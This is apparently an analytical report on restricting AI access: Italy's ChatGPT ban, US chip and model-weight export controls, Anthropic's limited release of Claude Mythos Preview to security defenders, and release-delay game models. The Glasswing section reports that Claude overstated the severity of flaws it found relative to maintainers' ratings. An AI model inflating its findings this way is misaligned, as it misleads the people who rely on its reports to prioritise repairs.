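Evasion also means that the studies underestimate what a user loses when access really stops. They average over everyone in Italy, including people who never used ChatGPT and people who kept using it through a VPN. If neither group lost anything, then:

average loss = loss per affected user × share who used ChatGPT × share of those users who did not evade the block

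If 40% of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a quarter of those users evaded the block, an average loss of 6.4% across all Italian developers would mean an average loss of about 21% among those who lost access. Nobody knows either share, because GitHub does not record who used ChatGPT.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out a large effect from VPNs by examining only the first week, assuming few people had installed one by then. The jump in searches on the first working day makes that assumption doubtful.

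### What the loss might be today

These results are old and concern a much weaker and less widely used system. ChatGPT was four months old when the suspension began, and programmers typically asked it a question and copied the answer into a program by hand. In 2026, coding agents write, run and correct software with little help. By February, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was making about 4% of all saved changes on GitHub, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

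*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, suggests how much more developers could lose now. It followed them as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Once they used autonomous agents, they saved 180% more changes than they would have without AI, but started only 50% more projects. If losing the tools simply reversed these gains, developers would save 64% fewer changes and start a third fewer projects. The loss could be larger if they have lost the habit of working without AI. It could also be much smaller, because a developer who loses one model in 2026 can usually switch to another, while Italian developers in 2023 had few other chatbots to use.

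Direct measurements of what users lose when a current model disappears are hard to find. After a Claude outage on February 24, 2026, NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reported a startup founder's claim of a 90% fall in productivity there, but the figure was an impression rather than a measurement. Planned experiments are also difficult. METR had trouble with selection when comparing developers' work with and without AI, and has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay so that more participants follow the rules.

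*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to work without any language model for four days. The participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long work would take, and one worked overtime. Some also understood their work better and felt it was more their own. The study did not measure output, and ten volunteers cannot represent a workforce. One of them, an undergraduate, said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

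## US limits on exporting AI computing and model weights

A government that has no power to suspend an AI model can still delay it by keeping computers from the company that builds it. The United States has tried this against Chinese developers since October 2022 through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues them. The controls affect cloud providers as well as chip makers, because a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one in another country.

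The broadest US attempt to restrict these exports was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have limited sales of AI chips to most of the world and added a new control on model weights. BIS issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply.

### Caps on chips

The framework divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips almost freely if the buyer's parent company was also from this group. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, could expect BIS to refuse nearly every application. All other countries, including Singapore, India and Poland, faced caps.

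BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP). *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), defines TPP as a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table converts the rule's main limits (BIS, 2025) into H100s.

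| What the limit covered | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One country that gave the US security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One specially approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Small purchases and chips for approved companies did not count towards a country's cap.

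The caps limited total processing power rather than the number of chips, so they would have allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. A country that could install 49,900 H100s could install only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Patel and colleagues estimated that one cloud company could use up a country's cap with a single cluster costing about $1 billion.

Cloud providers from the United States and its 18 partners could avoid the caps by getting BIS's approval in advance. They then had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within those 19 countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. US providers also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US provider with a million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 outside the 19 countries, including no more than 70,000 in Malaysia.

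### Licences for model weights

The framework also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning those whose weights are not published. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), the control covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That was about twice what Meta used to train Llama 405B, a large open-weight model. Companies from the partner countries could keep such weights in most other countries without a licence if the data centre was secure enough. BIS would normally have refused licences to other companies.

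BIS exempted any weights that a developer had published. It also designed the threshold to rise as open models improved. A closed model needed no licence if training it took less computing than matching the best published model would. The control therefore applied only where an open substitute was unlikely to exist.

The rule did not restrict hosted access, so foreign customers could still use the controlled models. A business in Malaysia, for example, could send questions to a model running in the United States. The licences were meant to stop other people from obtaining copies of the models, and would have cost developers few sales.

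To make theft harder, approved data centres had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer only narrow functions through it, such as answering questions. At about 63 kilobytes a second, extracting one terabyte of weights takes about six months.

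### The security argument

BIS argued that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and support cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance. It included friendly countries in the caps because chips sold to them could be used by Chinese developers. Patel and colleagues report that traders had been re-exporting Nvidia chips to China, and that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had been renting chips abroad without restriction. In Malaysia, companies were building about 3 gigawatts of data centres, as much capacity as Meta had worldwide in early 2024.

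One reason to limit where cloud providers build data centres, according to Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), is that they tend to build where power is cheap and governments offer financial incentives, and the United States cannot always rely on those governments to share its priorities or keep China out. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gave a commercial aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails." *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, infers that the government wanted other countries to depend on US technology before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

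The allowance for small purchases weakened the security case. Patel and colleagues warned that smugglers could keep buying in small quantities. Twenty shell companies, each buying the maximum, could have obtained about 34,000 H100s a year. Sellers had to report the shipments to BIS, however, so the purchases would have left a paper trail.

### The economic argument against it

Patel and colleagues expected the framework to hurt Nvidia, because Chinese companies would get fewer of its chips and Western demand probably would not make up the difference. Their forecast of weak demand now looks wrong, since Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term computing by the third quarter of 2026. If BIS keeps a chip from one buyer, Nvidia can sell it to another when chips are scarce, and loses the sale only when they are plentiful.

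The report predicted larger losses for companies building data centres in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East, and an advantage for Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It estimated that the big US cloud providers already kept enough of their computing at home and in partner countries to meet the location limits comfortably, while many foreign competitors would have faced caps. It called this regulatory capture, meaning that the rule served the companies it was supposed to restrain. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the industry, based these estimates on its own tracking of data centres.

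Rhodium Group objected that some of the caps and ratios defied market logic and that the framework split the European Union's internal market by treating only some member countries as partners. Nvidia, which profits from selling more chips, argues that broad access to American computing keeps foreign developers tied to US technology (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace).

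The risk of pushing customers to Chinese suppliers depends on whether China has chips to spare. Rhodium Group cites a press report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the share of Huawei's AI chips that came out working from 20% to 40% in about a year. Patel and colleagues rejected the idea that Huawei would gain influence abroad. In May 2026, Tan still described a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. Countries that reached the caps would therefore have had few alternatives at first, and any lasting loss of customers would have come later.

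### Withdrawal and a slow replacement

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that industry and US allies had protested the framework's effects. Because BIS never enforced the framework, nobody can test the forecasts of lost sales.

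The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, BIS made some direct sales to China easier. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from January 2026 BIS considered each application to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 on its merits, where it had previously presumed refusal. Sellers had to show that US customers had enough chips and that safeguards against remote use were in place.

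The withdrawal also caused confusion about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that the withdrawal raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies had used operations in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences. On May 31, 2026, BIS told exporters that Chinese-owned companies needed licences wherever they were. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed.

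### The dispute over renting chips

Chinese companies could still legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. According to Tan, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

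BIS could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to the chips they import. It had little power over chip rentals inside the United States, because selling chips to a US data centre is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would extend its power to these rentals by treating remote use of a chip as an export. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House later passed a revised version by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

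Supporters of the bill argue that it makes no sense to ban selling a chip to a customer who may legally rent it over the internet. They also argue that rented computing helps Chinese developers catch up with US companies and take customers from them.

Opponents reply that rentals bring revenue to US cloud providers and let the US government see what Chinese developers are doing. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. However, Chinese companies mostly rent data centres outside the United States, and Tan suggests that they do so partly because US agencies can see less there. The visibility argument is therefore weak for most of these rentals.

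Another objection is that the United States can cut off rentals only once, so acting early uses up a threat it might need later. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earths in response to wider export controls. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs. Cloud providers would also have to verify their customers' identities, which costs money and may persuade some foreign data centres to buy Chinese chips instead.

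### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on renting computing from foreign data centres, took effect on November 19. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement (2026).

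Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among them. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centres above the threshold that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will judge each application individually. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

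The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US companies are exempt if the required reporting takes place. As with the 2025 framework, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore expand in these countries more easily than local competitors.

Unlike the framework, the new rule does not cap how much computing most countries can have. It also formally abolished the framework, including the control on model weights. By then, however, the government had used export controls against one hosted model, Claude Fable 5.

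Chinese customers may still be able to avoid the rule by renting chips inside the United States, because it controls chips going to data centres abroad. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centres could send these customers to American ones. That would bring US cloud providers more revenue and make it easier for the government to monitor Chinese developers, but it would do little to delay them.

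### Later releases from Chinese developers

Two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, may release their next models later as a result. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German summary of reports from unnamed insiders, Z.ai had already moved its target for releasing GLM-5.5 from November 2026 to the end of the year, and the new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all access to foreign computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Nvidia chips outside China had been crucial to its previous model, Kimi K3.

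The rule took effect in the second half of November, so it can hardly explain the whole delay to GLM-5.5. Chinese developers were also finding it harder to distil US models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot had switched to distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out. The forecast for Moonshot also assumes that the company loses all foreign computing, but the rule still allows small rentals and licensed ones.

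If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its customers would be one model behind for half of each year. The new models might also be weaker, because Moonshot would have less computing power to train them.

Such a delay benefits US developers commercially. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) suggests that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have more time to keep professional customers. The delay could also make it more useful for US developers to hold back their own models. If a shortage of computing postponed the next open-weight substitute for a withheld US model from week 12 to week 24, attackers and defenders who depend on open models would both wait another 12 weeks.

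The benefit may not last, because restrictions give Chinese companies more reason to invest in their own chips and in training methods that need less computing. EconoTimes describes this as a long-term threat to Nvidia's sales.

### What the cloud providers lose

Tencent's contract works out at $80,000 per chip over the life of the deal, which gives a rough idea of the sales at stake. KIberblick puts the new threshold at about 330 B200s, so at that price a data centre could charge Chinese customers about $26 million in rent without needing a licence. Tencent's 15,000 chips are about 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 are about seven times.

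A contract of this size would be minor for the largest cloud providers, equal to about 0.2% of Amazon's $578 billion cloud backlog. Smaller companies in Asia that built data centres for Chinese customers have much more to lose. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. The market there should exceed $30 billion by 2030, though that figure includes customers the rule does not affect.

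A cloud provider's loss also depends on how quickly it finds another customer and at what price. If Tencent's contract ran for five years, it would bring in $20 million a month. A provider that lost the contract at the start and took three months to rent out the chips at the same price would lose $60 million, or 5% of the contract's value. If it then got only half the original price for the rest of the five years, it would lose about $630 million.

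## Claude Mythos Preview and early access for defenders

Export controls delay other developers' models, but in April 2026 Anthropic held back one of its own, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before the public had a model that capable. This head start lasted nine weeks, from April 7 until June 9, when Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5.

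### Who got access and what they paid

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven organisations joined at launch: the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. They were to use it for defensive work, such as searching for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

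Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use. After that, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. At those prices, a scan that read 10 million tokens of code and produced 1 million tokens of analysis would cost $375. Fable 5 later cost $10 and $50, according to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, so the same scan would cost $150.

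As partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft used the model to search their own systems for flaws. They also sold other participants access to it through their cloud services. The fees from about 50 customers were probably small, but early access gave the three companies a security advantage over smaller cloud providers. Amazon's cloud business reported that the model helped it strengthen some of its best-tested code, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the AI research group Epoch AI.

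Some defenders had more than nine weeks. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, and many partners had used the model for several weeks before the April announcement. Others had much less time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. They had to pass security checks before getting access, and Fable 5 went on sale a week after the June announcement.

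### Evidence that the model was dangerous

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. The company said so in the model's system card, a technical report it published at the launch, and judged that these risks remained low.

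Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's greatest concern in internal testing was the model's ability to build complete attacks from the flaws it found.

The strongest independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed them all. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded in 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before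 April 2025.

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed both simulations.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
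| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so these results alone don't show that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders and few security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, so the test did not measure whether it could break in. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

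Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It found that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The case for holding back Mythos Preview therefore rests mainly on its skill at building attacks, where it had a clear lead over its competitors.

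### What defenders found

Mozilla has the best-documented result. Firefox 150, released in the week of April 21, included fixes for 271 security flaws that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

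To take over someone's computer, an attacker usually needs other flaws as well as a highly rated one, because Firefox runs websites in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the program. Mozilla rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause and rarely tries to build a working attack. It found that some of the model's attempts to escape the sandbox failed because of changes engineers had made to Firefox years earlier.

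Mozilla had fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148 with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, so the total rose twelvefold within months. Mythos Preview was only part of the reason. In the meantime, Mozilla had built a system that ran many searches at once, tested each suspected flaw and discarded false alarms. It developed this system with Opus 4.6 and could simply switch to Mythos Preview when it arrived. More than 100 people also contributed code to the effort.

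According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the model found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Skilled attackers could therefore have found the same flaws, though with much more effort. Mozilla expects defenders to benefit more than attackers as finding flaws gets easier, because software contains a limited number of them and a defender can now hope to find them all.

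Other partners published less detail. In an update on May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them that serious. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

In contrast, Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, of low severity, in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It also raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already searched the code with other AI tools, and its lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws.

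Epoch AI also examined 21 organisations that took part in Glasswing. They disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Part of the rise may reflect spending, since the partners had up to $100 million of free use and were strongly encouraged to search. They might have found many of these flaws using older models with the same money and effort. Epoch AI's evidence that Mythos Preview saved work is stronger, because the model raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

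### How many flaws were fixed

A flaw that a defender has found but not fixed is still dangerous. Anthropic publishes vulnerability counts for open-source software that it searched with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the counts for May 22, two and a half weeks before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic (2026) gives the counts for November 2.

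| Open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and they were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Anthropic was also slow to check the model's findings. The six security firms it hired to confirm them had reviewed only 6,376 by November, and judged 94% of those to be real.

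Maintainers had patched few flaws by May partly because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic follows the customary 90-day deadline for publishing flaws, and it expected many more patches before the deadlines passed. But by late August, the deadline had passed for every report in the May count. Even if all 629 patches made by November had fixed flaws from that count, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of the 1,596.

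These counts are uncertain. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some patches. Anthropic also sent 1,129 of the reports in the May count without checking them first, so some were probably false alarms. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that many reports turned out to be duplicates, which the company removed from its totals in November.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit from about five months into the programme, found other inconsistencies. Anthropic's website reported 421 patched flaws at the time, but its detailed public list showed only 202. Claude had also overstated how serious the flaws were. Where both ratings existed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, whereas the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

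A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and does not track installations. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's fixes probably reached most of its users quickly, but an open-source component in a hospital device or factory controller may wait months or years for an update. Users also have less time to install patches. Garrity (2026) calculated in a separate VulnCheck report, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, that among flaws attackers used, the median time from publication to first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

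Businesses repaired their own code much faster, without having to persuade a volunteer to accept each fix. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to companies, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That model is weaker than Mythos Preview and any business could buy it, so a lack of access to Mythos Preview did not hold back most repairs.

### Lost sales

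Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model and the best available at many programming tasks. Delaying its release to hackers also delayed it for companies that wanted it for ordinary work.

Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day in the second quarter, which comes to about $8.0 billion over the nine weeks. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay cost Anthropic about $800 million in sales. The cloud providers would have lost about $61 million in fees, assuming they handled 48% of those sales and charged 16%.

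The actual losses may have been much smaller. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 during the same nine weeks, so customers had newer models to buy. The high price of Mythos Preview would have discouraged some customers. If Anthropic had no spare computing capacity, selling Mythos Preview would have meant selling less of its other models.

The free use cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because that figure is based on the price to customers, not the cost of running the model.

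### Defenders without access

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 participants after its expansion, so even if only 200,000 defenders needed the model, Anthropic had given access to about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This was a sensible way to ration access, because one repair to Windows or Linux protects millions of smaller organisations. But it did nothing for software that smaller organisations write for themselves, such as a regional hospital group's booking system, because neither Microsoft nor the Linux Foundation will look for flaws in it.

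Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but in most cases other people searched their code. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, equivalent to less than $4,000 for each of the more than 1,000 projects it had searched by May.

Foreign governments had little access at first. All eleven launch partners were American, and Anthropic's April announcement mentioned discussions only with US officials. AISI's tests gave the British government an independent view of the danger, but testing a model does not fix the flaws in a country's software. Other governments had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI published. In May, Anthropic said it would work with the United States and allied governments on admitting more partners, and the June group included organisations outside the United States.

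Not everyone left out objected. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, considered the security risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off."

In October 2026, Anthropic moved Glasswing's participants into a larger programme with three levels of access. Any qualified security team can now apply to the programme.

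### Publicity and scarce computing as motives

By late April, people were debating whether Anthropic was exaggerating an ordinary improvement to get attention, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Anthropic said the model's ability to build attacks was one of its main reasons for the limited release, so it may have had others.

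Independent evidence supports part of that explanation. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's comparison showed a real advance in attacking networks and exploiting flaws. The curl result and the partners' increased spending weaken the claim that Mythos Preview was far better at finding flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. Garrity concluded in July that the dangers had been overhyped relative to the evidence so far, but that judgement concerns attacks that had already happened, not what the model could do.

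Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve everyone. It charged two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as for the later Fable 5, which could mean that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. By the third quarter, the company was paying extra for computing under short-term contracts. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic gave defenders so much free use instead of selling it to the highest bidders. A shortage may have reduced how much revenue Anthropic gave up by restricting access, without being the reason for the restriction.

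### How well defenders used the time

Mozilla and other large companies that could repair their own software used the nine weeks well. Mozilla released its 271 fixes two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic also needed time to build safeguards. On June 2, it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, but only a week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic described them as imperfect. The less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, remained available only to selected partners, so defenders kept some of their advantage after June 9. A US government order soon interrupted access to both models.

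Mythos Preview had a competitor well before then. On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview, was already available for anyone to buy. But AISI had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably better at building attacks, so withholding it from the public still made attackers' work harder. Withholding it gave less protection against attackers who only needed help finding flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

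There is little sign so far that attackers have exploited the flaws Anthropic found. By late July, 126 of them had entered the public catalogue of known flaws, and Garrity could confirm that attackers had used only one. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, found that most attackers who used AI in the first half of 2026 used it to improve familiar methods rather than to run fully autonomous attacks. As with GPT-2, this is only weak evidence that the delay worked, and attacks often come to light months later.

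A longer delay would have done little for open-source software without more people to fix it. Between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and its count of patched flaws by about three. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. At about three patches a day, another nine weeks would have produced about 200 more patches. Anthropic could probably have achieved more in the original nine weeks by paying for more reviewers and maintainers, since its donations to open-source groups were worth only 4% of the free use it offered.

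## Two mathematical models of how long to wait

Mozilla was able to repair Firefox within nine weeks, but most open-source maintainers needed longer. Two papers from 2026 use mathematics to work out how long a developer should delay releasing a model. Landolt and colleagues treat the wait as a race between defenders and attackers, while Commey asks which people it actually delays. Both draw on an older economic model of when to publish software flaws.

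### The best deadline for publishing a flaw

Researchers who find a software flaw usually keep it secret for 90 days to give the manufacturer time to write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) works out the best deadline by modelling a public body that sets the period of secrecy and a manufacturer that then chooses when to release its patch. The manufacturer typically takes longer than is best for society, since much of the harm from an attack falls on users. The public body therefore does best to hurry the manufacturer by shortening the period of secrecy, though not to zero.

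Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves another way, such as by switching off the faulty feature, the public body can set an even shorter deadline. But this can leave society worse off, because some users have no such option.

Secrecy helps only until attackers find the flaw themselves. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in software security, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. AI could raise that figure by making flaws easier to find. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) uses another model to argue that publishing flaws can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for new ones. In that case hackers will attack whether or not the flaw is published, and an update at least protects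 the people who install it.

When attackers and defenders search with the same AI model, its developer can influence the race between them by deciding when each side gets access. Landolt and colleagues study this decision.

### How the release game works

The game has three players. The developer moves first and commits to a window length in weeks. Defenders receive the new model immediately, and attackers receive it when the window closes. A window of zero weeks is an ordinary public release. The developer can also keep the model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

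The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, and can then use that exploit every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the software, which often reveals the flaw.

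Every step except shipping has a fixed chance of success each week, which depends on the AI model used by the side taking that step. After a patch ships, about a ninth of users install it each week, so the exploit does less damage over time. One unit of damage is a week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. The contest is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

The fixed ending lets Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards. They find each side's best move in the final week for every possible situation, use those results to find the best moves in the week before, and continue to the start. They repeat this for every possible window and choose the one with the highest payoff:

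developer's payoff = defender's welfare − weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay

The defender's welfare is the expected damage plus a small penalty for each step the defender takes, counted as a negative number. The developer in this game cares about that damage as well as its own costs, though a real developer might not care about the damage.

### Why the gap matters more than the shared level

Nobody can directly observe a model's chance of completing one of these steps in a week. Landolt and colleagues therefore asked five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to estimate it from published test results, with each copy playing a different kind of security expert. The panel put the weekly chance of building an exploit at 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Claude Mythos Preview. The estimated chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24% to 31%.

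A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the average times for the steps, plus a week for shipping, gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw.

| Models in use | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides use GPT-4o | 34.7 weeks | 39.3 weeks |
| Both sides use Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides use Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
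| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker uses Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If both sides switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender saves three weeks and the attacker saves more than four weeks. If only the defender switches, the patch comes out before the exploit is ready.

The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides advance together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare rises only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks become more frequent. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47. That lead adds 3.75 units, more than six times the gain from all the shared progress since GPT-4o.

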